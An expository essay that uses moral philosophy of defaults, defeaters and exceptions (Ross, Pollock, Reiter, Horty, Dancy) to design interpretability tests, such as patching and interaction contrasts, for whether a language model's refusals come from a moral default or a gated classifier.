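# Mechanistic evidence for moral defaults and for gated classifiers in neural networks

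## Background: moral defaults, exceptions and the parts of a language model

A moral default is a general rule that settles what to do unless something defeats it, such as "Do not disclose a patient's medical details." A doctor who follows this rule needs a special reason to disclose a diagnosis, but not to keep it private. A gated classifier can produce much the same behaviour without any such rule. It consists of a detector for a fixed pattern (here, a request for someone's medical details) and a fixed set of cues that switch the detector's output on or off. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests and grant others that look very similar. Either a moral default or a gated classifier could explain their answers to familiar requests, so researchers have to examine the computation inside a model to find out which one it contains.

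Danger to a third party outweighs the patient rule, while consent disables it. If a patient tells his psychiatrist that he is going to kill his former business partner, most people think she may warn the partner, even though the warning reveals what the patient said in confidence. The patient's privacy still matters, but the partner's life matters more. If a different patient signs a form that allows her to send his records to a new clinic, she may also disclose, but for another reason. By signing, he removed her privacy-based reason not to send them, at least for these records and this clinic.

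Any attempt to list all the exceptions to medical confidentiality will keep growing. The list needs to cover consent, danger to others, court orders, infectious diseases that doctors must report, and the unconscious patient whose sister has to be asked about his allergies. The exceptions also have exceptions, since consent obtained by threats doesn't permit disclosure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* similarly argues that a rule against killing needs an exception for self-defence, which needs an exception for excessive self-defence, and so on, perhaps without end.

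### Prima facie duties and two kinds of defeater

The idea of a duty that still holds when another duty outweighs it comes from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls it the most innovative element of his theory. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He should obviously break it. Kant, as Ross reads him, would allow no such exception to the duty to keep promises. G. E. Moore would allow it because he thinks our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, and preventing the accident produces more. Ross thinks both accounts are too simple. In his view, he has two duties, to keep his word and to relieve distress, and in these circumstances the second is "more of a duty". Against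 Moore, he argues that if keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do exactly as much good, he would not hesitate to keep the promise, and a theory that counts only the good produced can't explain why.

Ross calls each of these a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty outright if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. He lists fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but does not claim the list is complete. He also gives no formula for resolving conflicts between duties. The agent studies the situation until she forms a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing, but she cannot know that this opinion is correct.

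Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant a real feature of the situation that remains even when another duty prevails. Many philosophers now say "pro tanto" (to that extent) instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a bluffing game whose rules permit lying to the other players. A player seems at first to have a duty not to lie, but she has no such duty, so nothing has to outweigh it. The permission to lie works roughly like the signed form in the example of the patient's records.

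The epistemologist John Pollock named the two ways a reason can be defeated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, he built his account on an idea of Roderick Chisholm's and applied it to beliefs. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock describes a prima facie reason as one that creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and a defeater as a consideration that defeats such a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater undermines the connection between the reason and the conclusion without giving a reason to deny the conclusion. His standard example of undercutting is an object that looks red. If someone learns that red lights are shining on it, its looking red no longer supports the belief that it is red. The lights don't suggest that it is another colour, because red things also look red in red light.

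The distinction carries over to action with little change. Suppose the conclusion is that the doctor ought to withhold the diagnosis. The threat to the business partner is a reason to disclose, so it rebuts that conclusion, and since it is also the stronger reason, it outweighs the reason to withhold. The signed form undercuts, or disables, that reason. We can tell the two apart by asking whether the fact would still favour disclosure if there had never been a rule of confidentiality. The threat would, since somebody ought to warn the partner whatever the rules about records. But a signed form gives the doctor no reason to send the records anywhere if no clinic has asked for them.

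### Default rules

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for reasoning of this sort. Ordinary logic handles "birds fly" badly. "All birds fly" is false because of penguins, and "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and ..." obliges the speaker to finish the list. Reiter's default rule has three parts: a prerequisite that must be established, a consistency condition that nothing known may contradict, and a conclusion. For the patient rule it might look like this, where d is some piece of information and Withhold(d) means that the doctor ought to withhold it:

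> Medical(d) : Withhold(d) / Withhold(d)

In words, the rule is that if d is a medical detail about a patient, and it is consistent with everything known that the doctor ought to withhold d, then we conclude that she ought to withhold it. If the only known fact is Medical(d), the prerequisite and the consistency condition both hold, so the conclusion follows. If we also know that d reveals a plan to kill someone and (as a simplification) that a doctor has no duty to withhold anything that reveals such a plan, the consistency condition fails. The rule then doesn't apply, and the conclusion no longer follows.

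Standard deductive logic does not work this way. If some premises entail a conclusion, the same premises plus a new one still entail it. But a default's consistency condition is met only while certain facts are not known, so learning a new fact can block the conclusion. Logicians call reasoning with defaults non-monotonic. Väyrynen (2004) points out in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that someone who infers that Tweety flies, and then learns that Tweety is a penguin, can withdraw the conclusion while keeping every premise and without admitting that the first inference was unreasonable.

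Consent is harder to fit in. The patient's signature removes one reason for withholding his file, but others may remain. The file may also describe his sister's illness, for example, and his signature does not waive her privacy. Adding a fact that consent removes any duty to withhold would therefore be too strong. Adding "and the patient has not consented" to the consistency condition gives the right answers, but then every further disabling fact has to go into the rule as well, which brings back the unfinished list.

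Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the duty to warn is itself a default: if d reveals a danger to someone's life, and disclosure is consistent with what is known, conclude that the doctor ought to disclose. When a medical detail reveals such a danger, the prerequisites of both the confidentiality default and the warning default hold, and the conclusion of whichever is applied first blocks the other. Reiter's logic returns both results, each a stable set of conclusions called an extension, without choosing between them. The philosopher Richmond Thomason describes two responses in his review of John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*. A credulous reasoner picks one extension, perhaps arbitrarily. A sceptical reasoner accepts only the conclusions that the extensions share, which leaves this doctor with no advice on whether to disclose.

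Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a paper that preceded the book, uses this logic to explain what reasons are. In Thomason's summary, a reason is the premise of a default that someone uses to reach a conclusion. The fact that the detail is medical is a reason to withhold it because a default leads from that fact to that conclusion. Horty ranks the defaults by priority, and if the duty to warn ranks above confidentiality, only one extension remains. Further defaults can establish the ranking itself. For example, a hospital's code might rank threats to life above privacy, and a statute might overrule the code.

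Horty uses priorities between defaults to represent outweighing. To represent undercutting, he lets one default exclude another from consideration. The patient's consent then supports the conclusion that the confidentiality default is excluded for these records. It correctly gives no reason for or against sending them. A default that excludes another can itself be excluded. If someone forced the patient to sign, that fact can exclude the consent default, and the confidentiality default then applies again without being rewritten.

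Defaults have a limited advantage, because their number is finite and someone has to supply each one. The gain comes from how general they can be. A list entry such as "signed consent form" covers only that kind of consent, while the default "whoever a rule protects can waive its protection" covers a signature, a nod, a recorded message and a form in a language that the programmer never thought of.

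Thomason raises a problem about learning defaults that is important for neural networks, because they learn any rules they have from examples. Statisticians have good models of how a learner picks up probabilities, but a default is not a probability, even a very high one. Thomason doubts that anyone has a good account of what separates evidence against a default from a mere exception to it. A network in training sees some requests for medical details refused and others answered, and no label marks the answered ones as exceptions.

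### Whether moral principles survive their exceptions

The exceptions discussed so far leave the rule in place, but Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks that exceptions count against the rule itself. Particularism is the view that the features of each case, rather than moral principles, determine what is right. The main argument for it starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a fact that is a reason for an action in one context may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. For example, the fact that a detail is medical usually counts against passing it on. But when a family doctor refers a patient to a surgeon, the same fact counts in favour, because the surgeon needs the medical details and not the gossip. If reasons can vary in this way, particularists say, even the modest principle that a detail's being medical always counts somewhat against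 disclosure is false.

Holism without limits would put pain on a par with shoelace colour, which is implausible. Margaret Little, another particularist, accepts that any feature could matter morally in some story, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week". Dancy answers that some reasons "arrive switched on" and context may switch them off, while others arrive switched off until context switches them on. Pain counts against an action with no further explanation, but it counts in favour only if some additional fact makes it do so, such as its being part of an athletic achievement.

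McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that this distinction collapses if Dancy means it as a claim about the reasons themselves. Their first objection is that every reason depends on some background condition, if only that the agent is able to do what it favors. Dancy can answer this by setting aside conditions that apply to all reasons. Their second objection is harder to answer. If pleasure gives a reason to act unless it is sadistic, one can say that sadism defeats the reason, so pleasure is switched on by default, or that the absence of sadism enables the reason, so pleasure is switched off by default. McKeever and Ridge hold that these are two ways of stating the same view. Likewise, for the patient, "consent defeats the duty" and "lack of consent enables the duty" give the same verdict in every case.

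This looks like a strong objection to Dancy, but it has less force against a claim about mechanisms. Two circuits can give the same output for every input even if one computes a consent signal and subtracts it, while the other produces nothing until it receives a no-consent signal. An engineer with access to the wiring can tell them apart.

Defenders of default principles have a reply to the larger argument that holism rules out principles, and Horty's paper applies his theory directly to that argument. In a system of defaults with exclusions, whether a fact works as a reason depends on what else is true. Consent can exclude the reason that a detail being medical would otherwise provide, and a referral can introduce a default that supports the opposite conclusion. This is holism, but it results entirely from general rules, so holism alone doesn't show that there are no principles. A particularist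 can answer that the stock of defaults would have to be infinite, or that nobody could ever state it, but this further claim needs its own argument.

Väyrynen, who also defends principles, argues that how often something undermines a moral reason depends on what the world happens to contain, which a theory of reasons should not try to settle. Similarly, "Birds fly" tolerates exceptions, and its truth does not depend on how many existing birds fly. In a clinic where nearly every patient signs a release, staff disclose far more often than they withhold, but confidentiality is still their default. For the same reason, a count of how often a language model refuses, on whatever prompts a researcher happened to collect, is weak evidence of the model's default.

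The two camps also disagree about how people learn to use moral words. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that people can apply "right" competently to endless new actions after meeting only a finite number. They conclude that right actions must share a pattern that people have picked up, and that such a pattern would amount to a principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy replies that people may have learned a prototype instead, just as they recognise a penguin as a bird because it has enough of the typical features, though no feature belongs to every bird. Researchers can study a network without settling this dispute, but Dancy's reply is a reason not to assume that good performance on new cases comes from a rule that anyone could state.

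### A gated classifier for the same rule

The following machine handles the patient rule without a default. Its detector, D, outputs 1 when a message asks for a named person's medical details and 0 otherwise. Its gate, G, outputs 1 when the message contains a cue from a fixed list, such as "has consented" or "danger to life", and 0 otherwise. The machine refuses when D is 1 and G is 0, and otherwise complies. Its designer chose the cues by thinking about privacy and its limits, but none of that reasoning is in the machine.

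The rows below compare it with a reasoner that holds confidentiality as a default and recognises whatever is relevant to that default. In each row, somebody asks for Mr Hale's diagnosis.

| What the message adds | Default with open-ended exceptions | Gated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse | Refuse |
| He has consented to its release | Comply | Comply |
| His condition makes him a danger to life as a bus driver, and his employer is asking | Comply | Comply |
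| He described the illness in his own published memoir | Comply | Refuse: no cue on the list |
| He has consented to a change of diet | Refuse | Comply: the cue matches |

The columns agree in the first three rows, which are familiar cases. A designer can get the same agreement on any finite collection of cases judged by someone who reasons by defaults. The designer notes which facts accompanied each exception and puts them on the list, and the resulting gated classifier matches the reasoner's verdict on every case in the collection. Matching a larger collection only requires a longer list.

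The last two rows give an exception that the designer did not foresee and a false exception, which is worded like an exception but supplies no reason to set the rule aside. Behaviour on such cases is informative, but it does not settle whether a system has a real default or is a classifier with a list of exceptions. A classifier with a longer list passes both cases, and a reasoner with a real default may fail the memoir case because it does not know the book. The verdicts also do not show how an exception works. Mr Hale's consent and the danger to his passengers both lead to "comply", whether the exception disabled the default or outweighed it, and whether or not some trace of the defeated duty (a "moral remainder") persists. These possibilities differ in how the computation that produced the answer is organised. Fixedness cannot distinguish a classifier from a reasoner, since every finite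 network is a fixed function of its input.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A chatbot builds its reply by repeating this step, one token at a time. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", so a researcher can often measure a model's tendency to refuse from the probabilities at the start of the reply.

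A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, a layer computes an update u from the current vectors and adds it to the token's vector h, giving h + u. This running sum is called the residual stream. Early layers affect the answer only by adding to this stream, which later layers take as input. The numbers that the network computes on a given input, including those in the stream, are called activations.

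Attention heads and feed-forward blocks produce the updates. Attention heads move information between tokens. In the message "Mr Hale has consented; what is his diagnosis?", a head may copy information from "consented" to the last position, where the reply begins. Feed-forward blocks transform the information already at each position, for instance by combining a signal for medical content with a signal for a request.

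A direction is a vector in activation space along which some feature varies. Researchers call a direction a harmfulness direction if the residual stream moves one way along it as requests become more harmful and the other way as they become more innocent. If r is a direction of length 1, the amount of the feature in a vector h is a single number, the dot product h·r.

To find out whether the activations contain some piece of information, a researcher trains a probe. She runs the model on many messages, half of which mention consent, records the vectors at one layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts from each vector whether the message mentioned consent. A probe that succeeds on new messages shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a model may represent consent very accurately and refuse whether or not the message mentions it.

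Showing that a network uses a direction or component requires an intervention. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the stream while the model runs, changing h to h + αr for a chosen strength α, and observes how the output changes. If adding a supposed refusal direction makes the model decline to share a soup recipe, the direction can cause refusal, but ordinary refusals may not depend on it. Ablation tests whether they do. Ablating a direction means subtracting its component from the stream, so that h becomes h − (h·r)r, while ablating an attention head means replacing its output with zeros or an average. If refusals disappear after an ablation, the network needed that part to refuse those messages. However, ablation can put the network into a state that no real message would produce, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the feature of interest.

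Interchange interventions, often called patching, reduce this problem by using values that the network itself has computed. The researcher writes two matched messages, one saying that Mr Hale has agreed to the release of his diagnosis and the other that he has refused. She runs the model on the first message and saves one activation, such as the output of a single head. Then she runs it on the second message with the saved activation in place of the original. If the model now discloses the diagnosis, that activation carried information about the agreement that later layers use. If nothing changes, she tries another head or layer, though when two heads carry the same signal, swapping either one alone may have no effect. The choice of messages also matters. If they differ in wording as well as in Mr Hale's decision, she can't tell which difference the swap transferred, and a gated classifier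 would respond to the wording of an exception.

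## Four network designs and what each predicts

Suppose a model discloses Mr Hale's diagnosis after reading that he has consented. Part of the network may have detected the consent by matching a phrase on a fixed list, or through a general ability to identify facts that bear on his privacy, including ones nobody thought to list. The consent may then have prevented a refusal by switching off the push towards refusal, or by adding a stronger push in the opposite direction while the first remained active.

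Asking whether the model has a moral default or a gated classifier combines two questions. The first is exception reach, which is whether the network recognises a fixed set of cues or an open-ended range of relevant reasons. The second is override mode, which is whether a recognised exception outweighs the default or disables it. A gated classifier has fixed reach and disabling exceptions, but each property can be changed without the other. An engineer could replace the list of cues with a component that judges relevance well, and leave the gate alone. She could also keep the list and rewire the gate so that each cue subtracts from the push to refuse instead of blocking it.

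Moral philosophers disagree about whether someone can accept one of a similar pair of claims without the other. According to holism, context can disable a reason. Particularism adds that nobody could finitely specify the principles by which context does so. Dancy thinks holism leads to particularism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls this doubtful.

If Ann borrows a book from Ben, she normally has a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from the library. *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* (Parent, 2011) models this case in Horty's default logic with two defaults. One leads from borrowing the book to returning it to the lender, and the other, which ranks higher, leads from the theft to returning it to the library. When the theft is known, the borrowing is no longer a binding reason. So a reason can lose its force in some contexts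 even when the system has only two principles.

Open-ended reach also needs a definition that a neural network could satisfy. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) uses "combinatorial function" for whatever takes us from the reasons in a situation to the rightness or wrongness of each action, and he reads particularists as claiming that this function is not finitely expressible. No network can meet that standard, because its weights finitely express everything it computes. But a finite system can still handle new cases. A pocket calculator correctly adds pairs of numbers that nobody has added before, whereas a printed table of sums covers only the pairs it lists. A network with open-ended reach would resemble the calculator. It would recognise an exception by its bearing on what the rule protects, even if no part of the network was dedicated to that kind of exception.

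The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that law needs this ability. According to Bagnoli (2015) in *Normative Defeaters*, Hart held that nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept such as "contract", because new exceptions can always arise. Bagnoli adds that a judge who meets a new exception has to consider whether the rule can accommodate it and keep its basic meaning.

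### Which philosophical account fits each design

Crossing the two modes with the two kinds of reach gives four designs. The gated classifier has fixed reach and disabling exceptions, and in ethics it most resembles a strict rule with a finished list of exceptions. Leitgeb, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, studies very simple networks that work this way. Their nodes are either on or off, and an inhibitory connection blocks another connection without suppressing the node that the blocked connection leads to. In his first example, node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, while node 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. Input to node 1 alone turns on nodes 2 and 3. Input to nodes 1 and 4 turns on node 3 but leaves node 2 off. We could read node 1 as "medical detail", node 4 as "consent" and node 2 as "refuse". Node 1 stays on when consent blocks its connection to "refuse", and it still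 activates node 3, which might stand for a reminder that medical records are sensitive.

A weighted checklist has fixed reach and outweighing exceptions. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* formalises the view of reasons that fits this design best, but then argues against it. The additive model treats a situation as a list of factors, each of which holds (+1) or fails to hold (−1). Each factor has a weight, positive if it favours the act and negative if it counts against it. One ought to act if and only if the weighted sum is above zero (a variant also allows zero). The factors are separable, meaning one factor's weight does not depend on which others hold. If the list of factors is complete and the weights never change, the model is a weighted checklist.

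Ross's theory of prima facie duties fits the design with open-ended reach and outweighing exceptions. His list of duties is short, but the duty to relieve distress applies to floods, lost children and many other cases he never mentioned. An outweighed duty also keeps its moral force, and Bagnoli likewise argues that moral considerations can remain important after being defeated.

Dancy's reasons that "arrive switched on" fit the remaining design, which has open-ended reach and disabling exceptions. Väyrynen's paper calls default reasons of this kind "pro tanto unless undermined". Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defines disabling more exactly. A consideration's default weight is its weight apart from any particular context, and its embedded weight is its weight in the case at hand. A disabler explains why a consideration with default weight has no embedded weight. In Bagnoli's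 example, a borrower has promised to return a book, but the lender then decides to give it to her. She is no longer obliged to return it, and bringing it back would mean rejecting a present.

Both open-ended designs could be genuine moral defaults. They use general rules that settle ordinary cases and give way to relevant reasons, even ones nobody foresaw. Horty's default logic can model either kind of reach, depending on how general the defaults are.

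### A toy network

The following network is an invention for illustration, and its numbers come from no real model. Its output is the refusal log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. Zero means an even chance, and a log-odds of L corresponds to a refusal probability of 1/(1 + e^−L). Let D be 1 when a message asks for someone's medical details and 0 otherwise. Let E be 1 when the network has recognised an exception and 0 otherwise. The log-odds start at −3, so the network nearly always answers a request for a soup recipe. The confidentiality default adds 6. An exception either subtracts 5 or cancels the default's 6:

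> Outweighing: L = −3 + 6D − 5E
>
> Disabling: L = −3 + 6D(1 − E)

Each formula gives four cases.

| Case | Outweighing | Disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither signal (a soup recipe) | −3 (5% refusal) | −3 (5%) |
| Default alone (Mr Hale's diagnosis) | +3 (95%) | +3 (95%) |
| Exception alone (a recipe he has agreed to share) | −8 (0.03%) | −3 (5%) |
| Both (his diagnosis, with his consent) | −2 (12%) | −3 (5%) |

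Reach does not appear in the formulas because it only determines when E equals 1. Suppose Mr Hale described his illness in a published memoir and no cue covers memoirs. In a fixed-reach network, E stays at 0 and the log-odds stay at +3. In a network with open-ended reach that recognizes the memoir's relevance, E becomes 1 and the log-odds fall to −2 or −3, depending on the mode.

The columns differ in the bottom row only because we chose 5 for the exception, so the difference doesn't show that a higher refusal rate in permitted cases is a sign of outweighing. If the exception subtracted 6, both columns would have −3 in that row, and the designs would differ only when the exception occurs without the default.

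Yes-or-no verdicts are even less informative. Both modes refuse when the default is present without an exception, and comply otherwise. Keeling's weighted sum can reproduce this pattern with a weight of 1 on the default and −1 on the exception, because the sum is above zero only when the default holds and the exception does not. Leitgeb similarly notes that a neural network whose neurons have binary outputs and fixed weights can behave identically to an inhibition net, although the first uses weighted sums and the second uses gates.

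Some patterns of verdicts rule out a single weighted sum. In one of Keeling's examples, a bomb goes off only if one of two switches is up and the other is down. Both are up now, and two villains each plan to flip one, so we ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. Suppose each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1, and the weighted sum must be negative when there is no reason to panic. Then w₁ + w₂ must be negative, because both villains might succeed, and −w₁ − w₂ must be negative, because both might fail. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Medical confidentiality with a single exception does not have this structure.

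A weighted checklist can handle an exception to an exception, but with some difficulty. Suppose someone obtained Mr Hale's consent by threats, and a threat signal adds t to the log-odds of refusal. To restore refusal of the request for his diagnosis, t has to be more than 2, since −3 + 6 − 5 = −2. But the threat signal also pushes towards refusal when the only request is for a soup recipe, so t has to be less than 3 for the network to still answer that request. At t = 2.5, the network refuses the coerced disclosure 62% of the time and the soup recipe 38% of the time. In a gated network, the threat can block the consent signal without affecting the soup recipe.

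### Removing one signal at a time

A researcher can first remove the exception signal in a permitted case by patching in an activation from a matched message in which Mr Hale does not consent. In the toy network, this sets E to 0 and the log-odds return to +3 in all four designs. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the designs, but it can confirm that she has found the exception signal, which she needs for the later tests. This check can fail if the message contains two exceptions and either one is enough to disable the default, because removing only one then changes nothing.

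Removing the default signal in the same permitted case is more informative. In the outweighing designs, the default still contributes 6 when the model complies, so removing it moves the log-odds from −2 to −8. This push towards refusal, which persists after the exception has prevailed, is residual pressure. The disabling designs have none, so their log-odds stay at −3. The researcher has to measure log-odds to see the difference, because the model most likely complies before and after the removal under either mode.

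A shift of zero, however, could mean either that the exception disabled the default or that the researcher removed a signal that never mattered. She can tell which by removing the same signal in the ordinary case, where the message contains no consent. This should move the log-odds from +3 to −3 under both modes. If the log-odds don't move, she has not found the default signal, and the zero shift in the permitted case is not evidence for or against the override mode.

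The direction in which she patches also matters. In noising, the researcher starts from an original run and swaps in activations from an altered message. In denoising, she starts from the altered run and restores original activations. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections in a network by three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs every input to have an effect, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums the contributions of its inputs. Disabling in the toy network is an AND gate, since refusal needs both the default and the absence of an exception. Outweighing is an ADDER. They prove that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

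Denoising can miss a disabling exception in the toy example. The original run is the ordinary refusal, and the altered run contains the exception but no request for medical details. Under disabling, the altered run has log-odds of −3. Restoring the default signal leaves them at −3 because the exception still blocks it, and removing the exception leaves them at −3 because there is nothing to unblock. Each signal therefore looks irrelevant, although changing both at once raises the log-odds to +3. Under outweighing, the altered run starts at −8. Restoring the default signal alone raises the log-odds to −2, and removing the exception alone raises them to −3. Comparing noising and denoising results can therefore distinguish the gates, but only if both methods measure importance on the same scale. Chen and colleagues warn that a mismatch can make some ADDER connections look like AND or OR gates.

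### The interaction contrast

Ethicists often compare two cases that differ in a single factor and conclude that the factor matters if the verdicts differ. The additive model justifies this method, which Keeling treats as an advantage of the model. If the factors interact, though, one comparison may be a poor guide to other cases. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of only limited use alone. To find out whether two factors interact, we need to make the comparison twice, with and without the second factor.

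The interaction contrast does this for the default and the exception. Writing L(D, E) for the refusal log-odds in each case, it is

> I = L(1, 1) − L(1, 0) − L(0, 1) + L(0, 0)

or the log-odds with both signals present, minus the log-odds with each alone, plus the log-odds with neither. Under outweighing this is −2 − 3 + 8 − 3 = 0. Under disabling it is −3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = −6. We can also regroup the terms as the default's effect when the exception is present, minus its effect when the exception is absent. Under outweighing that is 6 − 6, and under disabling it is 0 − 6. The contrast therefore combines the test in the permitted case with the check in the ordinary case.

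The result depends on the scale. If we put refusal probabilities into the formula instead of log-odds, the contrast is about −0.79 under outweighing and −0.91 under disabling, and both designs seem to have a strong interaction. This happens because probabilities can't fall below zero. The exception lowers the refusal probability of Mr Hale's diagnosis by 83 percentage points, but the recipe starts at 5% and can fall by at most 5 points. Log-odds suit a language model better because the model computes a score for every possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the log-odds between two tokens is the difference of their scores.

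Complete disabling is less sensitive to this problem. Three of its four cases have equal log-odds, so any rescaling that preserves the order of the values keeps those three equal and the ordinary refusal different, and the contrast can't become zero. But a crude enough measure produces the same pattern for outweighing. If the researcher records only whether the model complied, log-odds of −8, −3 and −2 will usually all count as compliance, and the exception will appear to disable the default.

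An exception that the network doesn't recognise also gives a contrast of zero. The memoir then changes neither the ordinary refusal nor the soup recipe, so the contrast is 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = 0, as under outweighing. The researcher therefore has to check that the exception lowers the refusal log-odds at all before inferring anything about override mode.

### Predictions, and two mistaken inferences

The table gives the toy network's predictions for the kinds of exception described. The second and third columns refer to a permitted case with a recognised exception.

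| Design | Remove the exception signal | Remove the default signal | Interaction contrast | Novel exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reach, disabling (gated classifier) | Returns to +3 | No shift | −6 | Stays at +3 |
| Fixed reach, outweighing (weighted checklist) | Returns to +3 | Shift of −6 | 0 | Stays at +3 |
| Open-ended reach, disabling | Returns to +3 | No shift | −6 | Falls to −3 |
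| Open-ended reach, outweighing | Returns to +3 | Shift of −6 | 0 | Falls to −2 |

Finding a gate in a network does not show that the network is a mere classifier, because a disabling defeater is also a gate. This matters for researchers who trace how a model refuses, since they may find gate-like circuits. A person who fully understands confidentiality, and why a patient may waive it, should give the duty no weight when the patient has freely agreed to the disclosure. If that understanding has a mechanism, it should produce a contrast of −6 for consent, the same as the simplest keyword filter.

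Residual pressure doesn't show that a network holds a principle, either. A conscientious doctor who warns a patient's intended victim has something like it, because she still regards breaking the patient's confidence as bad, but a simple spam filter can have it too. Suppose a filter adds 6 points to an email's spam score when the email contains "free money" and subtracts 5 when the sender is in the user's address book. When a friend's joke about free money reaches the inbox, deleting the phrase would still lower the score by 6 points. The filter has residual pressure and an interaction contrast of zero, but nobody would say it holds a principle about unwanted mail.

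Only the last column distinguishes fixed from open-ended reach, and it provides evidence about override mode only if the exception succeeds. False exceptions are less useful for determining reach, because a designer can make a crude cue more precise and still have a fixed list.

### Graded and mixed designs

Real exceptions may be neither purely outweighing nor purely disabling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts disablers with attenuators, which weaken a reason without removing it, like a dimmer instead of a switch. Both can go into the toy formula at once:

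> L = −3 + 6D(1 − gE) − sE

Here g is the fraction of the default that the exception cancels, and s is the amount the exception subtracts directly. Pure outweighing has g = 0 and s = 5, and pure disabling has g = 1 and s = 0. With g = 0.5 and s = 2, the permitted case has log-odds of −2, the same as in pure outweighing, and the ordinary case is still at +3. But removing the default signal in the permitted case shifts the log-odds by −3, and the interaction contrast is −3. In this simple model, the four cases are enough to recover g and s, because the exception alone lowers the log-odds by s and the interaction contrast equals −6g.

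A contrast of −3 may also be an average of two different modes. Mr Hale's consent ought to disable the duty of confidentiality, while the danger to his bus passengers ought to outweigh it. A network that got both right would have contrasts of −6 for consent and 0 for danger. Averaging equal numbers of the two cases gives −3, a value that no single case has. Override mode is therefore a property of each kind of exception, not of the whole network, and a researcher who pools her test messages may report a dimmer when the network has a switch for consent and a scale for danger.

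The contrast can differ modestly from zero without a gate. In Tucker's example, the reason to help either Bert or Ernie alone weighs 10 units, but the reasons to help both together weigh 18 instead of 20. The contrast is 18 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −2 because each extra benefit counts for slightly less. Signals in a neural network can combine in the same way, for example when a component's output levels off as its input grows. A small negative contrast is therefore weak evidence of disabling, particularly when the default still has a large effect in the permitted case.

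A more serious confusion arises if the network computes exception signals only when a default is active. This would be sensible, since there is little point in checking for consent when a question involves nothing confidential. Suppose that consent subtracts 5, but that the consent signal appears only when the confidentiality signal does. Removing the default signal then also removes the consent signal, and the log-odds move from −2 to −3 instead of −8. The interaction contrast is −5, which looks very much like disabling. Berker describes the same difficulty with an imaginary physics in which removing one particle can change the forces that the others exert, so removing a particle no longer reveals what its own force was. In a network, the researcher can avoid this problem by holding the consent signal at its recorded value while she removes the default signal. The log-odds will then fall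 to −8.

Outweighing and disabling can also occur in sequence. The philosopher John McDowell holds that when virtue requires someone to refuse a third donut, her enjoyment of it is no longer any reason to eat it. The encyclopedia entry calls one version of this odd, because reasons that only narrowly outweigh her enjoyment would then stop it from counting at all. A network like that would be easy to build, with a component that compares the default with the exception and then shuts off the weaker one. Removing the default signal in a permitted case would leave the log-odds unchanged, just as in a disabling design. To distinguish the two, the researcher could strengthen the default. A strong enough default would outweigh the exception and restore the refusal, whereas a true disabler should work however sensitive the diagnosis is.

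Finally, a network may keep the default at full strength but prevent it from affecting the verdict. Joseph Raz's exclusionary reasons have this structure. In the encyclopedia's example, someone promises to spend a bonus only on what is best for her daughter. Her enjoyment of coffee is still a reason to buy an espresso machine, but she may not act on it. Exclusion and disabling predict the same refusal log-odds, since the default has no effect on the decision in either case. They would differ further upstream, where a probe might still read the default signal at full strength under exclusion. But a probe would also find node 1 fully active in Leitgeb's simple gate, so a readable signal doesn't show that the network implements exclusion.

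## Checking the tests on systems whose structure is known

In the toy network, an interaction contrast of −6 means that the exception disables the default, because the network's formula is written that way. In a real language model, the same number could appear because the researcher removed the wrong direction or because her matched messages differ in a way she didn't notice. To find out how often her tests go wrong, she has to run them on systems whose structure she already knows.

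Scientists call such systems controls. A positive control has the property the test is supposed to detect, so a test that finds nothing has missed it. A negative control lacks the property, so any detection is a false alarm. When a laboratory tests patients' blood for a virus, it also tests one sample that contains the virus and one that doesn't. The tests on networks cover several properties, so one system can be a positive control for some and a negative control for others. A network with a hand-built gate, for example, is a positive control for disabling and a negative control for residual pressure and open-ended reach.

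### A hand-built gate

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe how to put such a gate into an existing model. Ordinary steering adds a refusal direction to the residual stream on every input, so the model also refuses harmless requests. Conditional activation steering adds it only when the prompt meets a condition. If h is a vector in the stream, v the refusal direction and α the strength, the rule is

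> h → h + f(s) · αv

Here s measures how closely h lines up with a second direction, c, called the condition vector. It is the cosine similarity between h and the projection of h onto c. The function f equals 1 when s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with eight billion parameters, harmful prompts had the lower similarity, so f equals 1 when s at layer 7 is below 0.048.

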